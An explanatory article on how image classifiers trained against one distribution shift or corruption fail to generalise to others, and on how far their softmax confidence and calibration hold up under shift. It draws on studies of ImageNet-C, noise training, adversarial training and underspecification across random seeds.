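# How Classifiers Specialise to Particular Distribution Shifts, and How Far Their Uncertainty Can Be Trusted

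## Classifiers, distribution shift and confidence

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a patch of a road-camera image "car", "truck" or "bus". Most image classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they usually output a probability for every class along with their choice. They tend to do well on new inputs that resemble those examples but can fail, sometimes badly, on other inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use. A scanner from another maker or a foggy morning is enough to cause it.

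Engineers can train a classifier to withstand a given distribution shift, but the gain may not extend to shifts the training didn't cover. They can also use the classifier's probabilities to flag doubtful predictions, but the same network produces both, so a shift that causes wrong predictions may also make the probabilities unreliable.

### Training and the held-out test

Training is a search for a function with low average error. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the usual formal set-up. Inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ come from an unknown distribution $P$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. The quantity to minimise is the risk, the expected loss on new data:

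$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows $P$. What engineers do have is a sample of $n$ labelled examples, so they minimise the average loss on the sample, called the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Supervised deep learning, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) puts it, is empirical risk minimisation over sets of neural networks.

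The obvious loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that practitioners do not minimise this loss directly because doing so is NP-hard even for linear rules, and because the standard training method adjusts the network by following the slope of the loss, and a step function gives it no slope to follow. They minimise a smooth substitute instead, which for neural classifiers is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. With either loss, the objective depends only on how the network classifies the inputs in the sample, and not on what it does with other inputs.

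A low training error is poor evidence of a low risk. By the law of large numbers, an average of many independent terms settles near its expected value, but the terms of the training error are not independent, because the trained function depends on every training example. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that this error typically underestimates the error on new data, sometimes by a large margin. For example, a lookup table that memorises its examples has a training error of zero but is useless for anything else. The remedy is to set some labelled data aside and score the finished classifier on them. Because the function is fixed before the test data are used, the terms are independent and the law of large numbers applies. If the true error rate is 5%, a test on 10,000 images estimates it with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/10{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points.

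One condition for that precision is that the test set stays fresh. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that developers who tune settings or compete on a leaderboard score many models on the same held-out data, and so end up fitting that data too.

The more important condition here is that training data, test data and future data are all independent draws from the same $P$. This is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. If the classifier is used on data from another distribution, the test score is a precise estimate of its performance on $P$, not on the new data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) argue in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that clinical practice often violates the assumption. They add that data encountered after deployment come without correct labels, so a hospital may have no direct way to measure any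 drop in performance. This is why the classifier's own confidence is of interest, since it can be computed without labels.

### What can change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(Y\mid X)$, does not. For example, rain changes how a truck looks to a road camera, but the correct label is still "truck". Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, combined traffic images from four public driving datasets, added simulated rain and fog, and found that classification accuracy fell below 80% in heavy rain.

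Covariate shift can do harm even though $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, because a network learns that relation only where it has examples. A perfect model of $P(Y\mid X)$ would carry over, but Castro and colleagues stress that there are no guarantees about kinds of variation missing from the training data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned the simple texture that the engine used for every roadside.

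Label shift is a change in the class frequencies $P(Y)$ while each class still looks the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of pneumonia cases on a hospital's X-ray machine and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. If half the patients have pneumonia, a positive result is right 90% of the time. If the same machine and classifier are moved to a screening clinic where 5% of patients have it, a positive result is right only 32% of the time. Researchers can reproduce label shift by resampling a test set to a chosen class balance, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) does for pneumonia in chest X-rays.

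The relation between input and label can also change, which textbooks call concept shift. For example, two hospitals may grade the same scan differently because they follow different scales. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution except recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the data again. Confidence can't be used to detect this shift, because a classifier computes it from the input alone. Dive into Deep Learning imagines a world in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" is now a "dog". The classifier's confidence would be the same as before, but its correct "cat" predictions would now be wrong.

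Real cases usually mix several types of shift. Castro and colleagues describe a brain-tumour model developed on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older patients and then used with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners on a different population. Image quality, brain size and the frequency of each tumour type all change. The scanner change alone is hard to classify, because a weaker scanner may lose detail needed for the diagnosis, in which case $P(Y\mid X)$ changes too. Castro and colleagues call the scanner change acquisition shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists differing scanner makers and protocols as a common cause of covariate shift. Calling such changes covariate shift does little harm as long as the image still shows what the label records.

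### Graded corruptions and natural shifts

Researchers study covariate shift in a controlled way by deliberately corrupting images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which is built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It applies 15 types of corruption from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression), each at five severities, giving 75 versions of the test. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Researchers are meant to train networks without these corruptions, so that the benchmarks measure behaviour on corruptions new to the network. Four further corruptions, including speckle noise, are available for tuning.

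Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark scales each error rate by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. With $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and its average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a later and much better network, had an error of 23.9% on clean images against AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7%. That looks like progress in robustness. But Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error first and so measures only the damage that the corruption adds. There ResNet-50 scored 105%. It made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because it made fewer mistakes everywhere, and the corruptions cost it slightly more than they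 had cost AlexNet.

Whether blur counts as a shift depends on what was in the training set. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show that web-scraped collections such as LAION already contain many noisy, blurred and compressed pictures, so a model trained on such a collection may score well on ImageNet-C because the distortions are familiar. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new set is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. As the distortions grew, accuracy dropped much faster than on ImageNet-C, although the best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human observers. One large model's accuracy on the mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6% after training on the same distortions, so most of the mosaics had kept enough information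 to identify the object.

Natural shifts occur in real data rather than being generated by a script. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used eight tasks with natural shifts. In one, classifiers were trained to grade breast density on mammograms from a single scanner model, then tested on images from five others. Another used retinal photographs from three countries, taken with equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to phone cameras.

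Tests on synthetic corruptions and tests on natural shifts cannot replace each other. Diet and colleagues cite a large comparison by Taori and colleagues, which found little to no correlation between robustness to synthetic shifts and robustness to natural ones. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform at a new hospital. But natural shifts often change several things at once, and their severity can't be adjusted, so it is hard to tell what caused a failure. This makes corruptions more useful for studying how specialisation works, while natural shifts are better for judging whether it matters.

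### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ of the $C$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Say a road-camera classifier gives logits of 3 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts "car", and its confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability, is 84.4%.

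Only the differences between logits count. Adding 10 to all three changes nothing. Doubling them, to 6, 2 and 0, leaves the order of the classes alone but raises the confidence to 98.0%, so the same decision can come with very different degrees of apparent certainty. (Temperature scaling, a common repair, exploits this by dividing all logits by one constant.)

Confidence ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Predictive entropy takes it into account:

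$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

For the car, the entropy is $0.207 + 0.357 + 0.192 = 0.756$ bits. With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, when all are equally likely. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, 50%, but entropies of 1 and 1.5 bits.

The 84.4% can be read as the chance that the object is a car if the classifier's distribution is the same as the distribution of the test data. Under that condition, one minus the confidence equals the probability of an error, as Detavernier and De Bock (2025) explain in *Robustness quantification*. Under shift there is no reason to expect the two distributions to match, and even without shift, a classifier trained on finite data only approximates the test distribution.

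### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that of all predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of the discrepancy is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

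$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If 60 of 100 predictions average 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 40 average 65% confidence and 50% accuracy, the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.09$.

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares the whole list of probabilities with the truth, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise:

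$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{C}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2$$

The prediction above scores 0.04 if the object is a car and 1.50 if it is a truck, where lower is better. Roschewitz and colleagues report both measures because ECE covers only the chosen class and depends on the binning, while the Brier score covers all classes but also reflects the classifier's accuracy. The Brier score can therefore improve without better calibration.

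Ranking quality is a different property, which describes whether correct predictions get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ordering.

A classifier's confidence can match its accuracy without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 90 of 100 scans are healthy. Classifier A answers "healthy" every time at 90% confidence, which is the base rate. Classifier B also gets 90 scans right, but it reports 62% confidence when it is right and 55% when it is wrong, so its confidence distinguishes the two but is far below its accuracy.

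| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Classifier B | 90% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.32 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a radiologist find the ten scans to look at again. B's confidence values are far too low to read as probabilities, yet a threshold at 60% would separate every error from every correct answer. (ECE also depends heavily on the choice of bins. Putting all of B's predictions in a single bin lowers its ECE from 0.40 to 0.29.) Weighing the risk of an operation requires calibration. Selective prediction, where the system answers only above some confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person, depends on ranking, although choosing a threshold that keeps errors below a stated rate also depends on the actual confidence values.

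Anyone who uses a classifier with a new scanner or in new weather needs to know whether robustness to one shift carries over to others. They also need to know whether the classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy, and whether it falls most on the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

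## Networks trained on one image corruption and tested on another

Researchers check whether robustness carries over by training a network on images with one corruption and testing it on images with another. The experiments that established specialisation this way date from 2018 to 2021 and mostly used ResNets, which are small by 2026 standards. These experiments are still the most direct evidence because the researchers knew exactly which corruptions were in each network's training data. That is hard to know for a model trained on web-scraped images, which is why LAION-C was created.

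### One distortion per network

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) first compared people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In a dark room, observers saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. They then picked one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair, so a guess would be right 6.25% of the time. Twelve experiments, with 82,880 trials in all, covered distortions such as blur, rotation, low contrast and noise. The networks did about as well as the observers when only the colours changed, but worse on nearly every other distortion and much worse on blur, rotation and uniform noise. Their mistakes were also concentrated in certain categories. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every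 picture.

The earlier networks had not been trained on the distortions, so Geirhos and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on each distortion separately, choosing the distortion's strength at random from the levels used in the test. For comparison, they trained another network only on undistorted colour photographs. The specialised networks beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortions they had trained on, so the architecture could handle each distortion once the training data included it.

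On other distortions, the specialised networks did slightly better than the comparison network in a few cases and worse in others. The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that both look like television static. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

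To test whether a single distortion was too narrow a training set, Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on every image type except one of the two kinds of noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight image types in their training mix, so a single network could learn them all. On the missing noise they scored 11 to 14%, although the mix included the other kind. A network trained on the missing noise scored over 70%.

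Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of distortions, with uniform noise applied to half the images and another distortion to the other half. These networks did better than those trained on a single distortion, even on a few distortions absent from their training. But they had also trained for twice as long, and a network trained on uniform noise alone improved with the extra time as well. The researchers therefore attributed much of the gain to longer training.

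The human results show that broad robustness to distortions is possible for at least one visual system. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, better performance on some inputs comes with worse performance on others. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this does not rule out doing well on many distortions, because distorted photographs are a narrow part of all possible inputs and people do well across most of that part. Their observers had never seen many of the exact distortions in the experiment, but they had some twenty years' experience of seeing through rain, dirty windows and poor light. Geirhos and colleagues have no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, only an informal impression that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise. The results do not show whether the fault in networks lies with the architecture, the data or the training method.

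### Overfitting to the strength of the noise

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Standard training gave 74.6% accuracy on the corrupted images. Adding Gaussian noise to every training image raised average accuracy to 80.5%. Accuracy rose greatly on the noise corruptions, which include Gaussian noise, but fell on the digital and weather corruptions.

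Part of the trouble comes from the geometry of the noise. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, so the squared length of the noise averages $d\sigma^2$, and the length itself is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.05 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 2.77$$

for $\sigma = 0.05$. With so many independent terms the length hardly varies (its standard deviation is about 0.035). Almost every training image therefore lies at the same distance from its clean original, on a thin shell around it. Training lowers the average loss on that shell and guarantees nothing about the space inside it, where the clean image and its mildly noisy versions are.

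Kireev and colleagues checked this by adding noise of varying strength to 1,000 test images. The network trained at $\sigma = 0.05$ had its lowest loss just below that value, and a higher loss under both weaker and stronger noise. They call this $\sigma$-overfitting. Their remedy was to leave half of each training batch clean, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. The effect was larger on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Adding noise to every training image there gave 46.7% accuracy on corrupted images even at the best of ten noise strengths, slightly below the 47.5% from standard training. Adding noise to only half the images raised accuracy to 55.2%. The half-clean network still did worse at some noise strengths than others, with a loss at $\sigma = 0.2$ about 1.6 times its loss at $\sigma = 0.45$.

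*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) also found that the best training level for a given level of test corruption was about the same level. For moderately corrupted inputs, training on clean or heavily corrupted data works less well than training on moderately corrupted data. But for any fixed training level, accuracy was highest on clean test inputs, whereas the network with $\sigma$-overfitting had a higher loss on clean images than on noisy ones. The two results may be compatible, since a network can become less confident on clean images, which raises its loss, without getting more of them wrong.

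Kireev and colleagues found that mild adversarial training avoids the problem. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, this method looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and trains the network's parameters $\theta$ on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Bigr]$$

Training covers the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each image. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose to 83.4%, with gains in all four groups of corruptions, and the expected calibration error on the corrupted images fell from 0.166 to 0.105. These improvements are surprising because most of the corruptions move an image more than ten times as far as the training changes did.

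Even so, accuracy on fog and contrast fell below that of standard training, and accuracy on brightness fell slightly. In a variant that limits the adversarial change to each pixel, a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy, but the commonly used 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than standard training. The best $\varepsilon$ was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, so any single value favours some corruptions over others. On ImageNet-100, adversarial training improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

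### Measuring the distance from training to test

If training helps only with corruptions that resemble the training images, a measure of resemblance should predict where it helps. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) noticed this effect in a small experiment with motion blur, described in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. None of their training augmentations included blur, yet the geometric ones reduced errors on blurred images, while the colour ones had no effect. Their training method overlaid several altered copies of a picture, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks much like motion blur.

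To measure such resemblance, they took a network trained without the augmentations under study and used its last hidden layer as a description of an image, $\hat f(x)$. They described a transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to that layer:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\bigr]$$

They then computed the average description of a corruption, drew 100,000 sample transformations from an augmentation scheme, and measured the distance from the corruption to the closest one. This is the minimal sample distance:

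$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \bigl\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \bigr\|$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of sampled augmentations and $c$ ranges over samples of the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues chose the closest sample rather than the average one because of another experiment. They trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low unless the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. A few similar examples were enough, so a broad augmentation scheme can help with a corruption even if it only occasionally produces images that resemble it.

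To test the measure, they trained a network on each of 512 augmentation schemes, which covered every combination of nine simple image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. For instance, schemes with sideways shifts lay closer to motion blur and gave lower errors on it. The measure worked badly for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies so much between images. It also failed to predict how well AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of image edits, would do on fog.

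A correlation on one benchmark doesn't show whether the gains extend beyond it, so Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, along with a CIFAR-10 version. They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space, and set the severities so that a network with standard training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The new corruptions include checkerboard patterns, sparkles and overlaid sine waves. The table gives error rates for standard training and four alternatives. AugMix blends several chains of simple edits, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and DeepAugment distorts pictures inside another neural network.

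| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Errors avoided, old / new (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 / 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 / 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 / 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 / 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage over standard training, while AugMix keeps more than half. The smaller gains also depended on which corruptions were in the set. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training.

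The new corruptions are probably not harder for good networks in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as more data or a newer architecture. Three had lower errors on the new set than on the old one, and the other two had errors at most 1.1 points higher. Researchers still use the CIFAR-10 version as a second test. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports results on it alongside CIFAR-10-C, and excludes the noise types in the test sets from its noise augmentation.

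### Noise training that carried over

One earlier result seems to contradict this. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training with Gaussian noise alone made a network more robust to many corruptions that aren't noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued training it with noise added to half of each batch. They tuned the strength of the noise, and $\sigma = 0.5$ worked best. Accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

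They chose the strength by its results on ImageNet-C, so the gain may be slightly flattering. But it is too broad to dismiss. Accuracy improved on nine of the twelve corruptions:

| Corruption | Standard training | With Gaussian noise | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% | +11 |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | +10 |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | +9 |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | +8 |
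| Zoom blur | 36% | 42% | +6 |
| Frost | 38% | 44% | +6 |
| Elastic distortion | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | +4 |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | +2 |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 0 |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | −2 |

Training on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test corruptions, also raised average accuracy on the same twelve corruptions, to about 45%. It raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 29% to 55% and on impulse noise from 24% to 49%. Impulse noise closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise, so this is the kind of transfer between noises that Geirhos and colleagues looked for but did not find.

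Rusak and colleagues also saw some specialisation in their own networks. In one run, they drew the strength of the training noise from the five levels used in ImageNet-C instead of fixing it at 0.5. This raised accuracy on the benchmark's Gaussian noise from 58% to 67% but lowered accuracy on the non-noise corruptions from 47.1% to 45.2%.

### Whether similarity explains both results

In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much training on one corruption improves robustness to another. For each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, they trained a network with half of every batch clean and tested it on the other 14. Their robustness score $R$ is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. To calculate the overlap of two corruptions, they take the gain in $R$ on one from training on the other, as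 a share of the gain from training on the tested corruption itself. They average this share over both directions and set negative results to zero. Suppose training on noise raises $R$ for noise from 0.4 to 0.8, and training on blur raises it to 0.6. Blur training then gives half of the gain that noise training does. If noise training gives a quarter of the gain on blur that blur training does, the overlap is 0.375.

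The different types of noise overlapped strongly with one another, as did the larger group of corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression). The pattern was nearly the same in two architectures.

This grouping fits the gains that Rusak and colleagues reported. Gaussian noise training raised accuracy by an average of 8 points on the six non-noise corruptions that damage texture (the four blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression), and by just under 2 points on the other six. Accuracy on brightness had little room to improve because it was already close to accuracy on clean images, but accuracy on fog and contrast had plenty of room and did not improve. The broad transfer was therefore mostly transfer to related corruptions, of which ImageNet-C contains many.

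Gains on ImageNet-C can also shrink or disappear on corruptions outside the benchmark. Laugros and colleagues found two corruptions that do not overlap with any of the benchmark's 15: a uniform border around the image, and a uniform square that hides part of it. They tested four networks known to do well on ImageNet-C. One, from Rusak and colleagues, had been trained against noise that a second network generates to raise its error as much as possible. It did worse than a standard ResNet-50 on both new corruptions, with normalised error scores of 58 against 53 for the border and 71 against 63 for the square. Two of the other networks also did worse on both, while AugMix was slightly better on one and level on the other. Mintun and colleagues likewise found that the noise-trained network reduced error by 9.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 3.8 on their set of dissimilar corruptions.

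The failure to generalise between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise is harder to explain, because the two look alike. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment, by Geirhos and colleagues, used "vastly higher noise severities". A rough calculation supports this. Geirhos and colleagues cut the contrast of each image to 30% before adding uniform noise between $-w$ and $w$, with $w$ as large as 0.9. The standard deviation of this noise is $w/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.52 at the highest level. That is equivalent to $0.52/0.3 \approx 1.7$ on a full-contrast image (ignoring pixel values cut off at black or white), whereas the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.38. On the same scale, three of the eight noise levels were well above 0.38.

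The two experiments also differed in the network's starting point and in the use of clean images. Clean images alone can't explain the difference in results, because the networks that scored 11 to 14% were trained partly on them. The starting point may matter more. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch, as Geirhos and colleagues had, than when they fine-tuned a pretrained network. Neither group tried the severe noise on a pretrained network, so the effects of severity and pretraining can't be separated.

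Similarity therefore reconciles most of the findings, provided that it is measured in the network's own features and takes the corruption's strength into account. How similar two corruptions look to people is a poor guide, as the two kinds of static show. Mintun and colleagues computed their distances separately for each severity, but on CIFAR-10-C and not for those two kinds of static, so this part of the explanation is still a conjecture. They also acknowledge that their measure doesn't cover every method. Training on photographs repainted in the style of artworks lost much of its benefit on their new corruptions, even though such images don't resemble the old corruptions either.

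Similarity between corruptions also cannot explain why training on one can make a network worse on another, since having nothing in common would suggest no change. Training with Gaussian noise on every image made networks worse on weather corruptions, and even mild adversarial training made them worse on fog and contrast. Stronger adversarial training reduced accuracy much more. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose accuracy on fog was 5.8%, compared with 45.8% for the standard network. The best-known explanation for these losses is based on whether a network learns to rely on coarse or fine detail in an image.

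## Why robustness to one shift can weaken robustness to another

Two classifiers can score equally well on clean test images while relying on different features, such as outlines or fine texture. Each fails when a shift damages the features it relies on. Training against one shift makes a classifier rely less on the features that shift damages and more on others, so it can do worse when a different shift damages those other features.

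### Equal test scores, different failures

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that have about the same error on held-out data but behave differently under shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested for this by training the same model many times and changing little except the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and other arbitrary details. They checked that the trained models had nearly the same test accuracy, then ran what they call stress tests, for example on corrupted images or photographs from an unfamiliar camera.

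They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet. They also ran the last stage of training 30 times for Big Transfer (BiT), a larger ResNet already trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across models in brackets. The corruptions are at the highest severity in ImageNet-C. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

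| Test images | 50 ResNet-50s | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, two ResNet-50s picked at random differ by about 0.1 points on clean images and by about 2.7 points on pixelated ones. Clean accuracy was no help in finding the better of the two, because its correlation with accuracy on each corruption was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So was the correlation between one corruption and another. A network that happened to cope well with pixelation was not noticeably better at low contrast. (With 50 networks, a correlation below about 0.28 would go unnoticed.)

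D'Amour and colleagues also studied a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies, which differed only in the random starting point of the last training stage, and tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' AUROC (here, the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher score than a healthy one) varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some of this was expected, because the new camera supplied only 287 images against 3,712 in the standard set, and small samples give noisier results. But the difference remained after the researchers allowed for sample size (p = 0.007). The calibration of two of the copies was nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one, so a calibration check on familiar cameras would have missed the difference.

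The random seed explains little of the average damage from pixelation. All 50 ResNet-50s lost more than 45 points of accuracy, and the seed affected only how much more they lost. But D'Amour and colleagues argue that changing the seed explores a small part of the possible variation, since engineers also make arbitrary choices about learning rates, batch sizes and much else. If so, the spread across seeds is a lower bound on how much robustness can vary among models with similar clean accuracy.

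Underspecification differs from a structural failure, in which the best score on the training distribution requires the wrong feature. One example of a structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the picture, so a classifier that ignored the ink would score worse on the test set. Every well-trained copy should therefore have the same fault. When copies with equal scores have different faults, some of them have found a better solution without losing clean accuracy, but the test score doesn't identify which ones.

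Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model six times from the same starting weights, with different random seeds that could affect only details such as the order of the training examples. On held-out recordings like those in the training data, the six versions' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest. Doubling the training data and adding harder recordings reduced the seed's effect on most of the measured gaps between groups of speakers, but did not eliminate it.

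If the same training method gives different results under shift from one run to the next, a single run of each method is weak evidence that one is more robust. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) reports medical imaging simulations in which variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

### Features that clean data cannot separate

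The reason is easiest to see when two features carry exactly the same information. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose that in all the training data

$$x_1 = x_2 = y + n$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise with variance 0.25. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Because the two features are equal, this is the same as $(w_1+w_2)\,x_1$, and the training loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same prediction for every clean input. All three have an accuracy of 97.7%, and no amount of further clean data could favour one of them.

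Adding noise of variance 4 to $x_2$ alone leaves the accuracy of the classifier with weights (1, 0) at 97.7%, because it ignores $x_2$. The accuracy of the classifier with weights (0, 1) falls to 68.6%, and that of the third, which is the average of the other two, falls to 81.4%.

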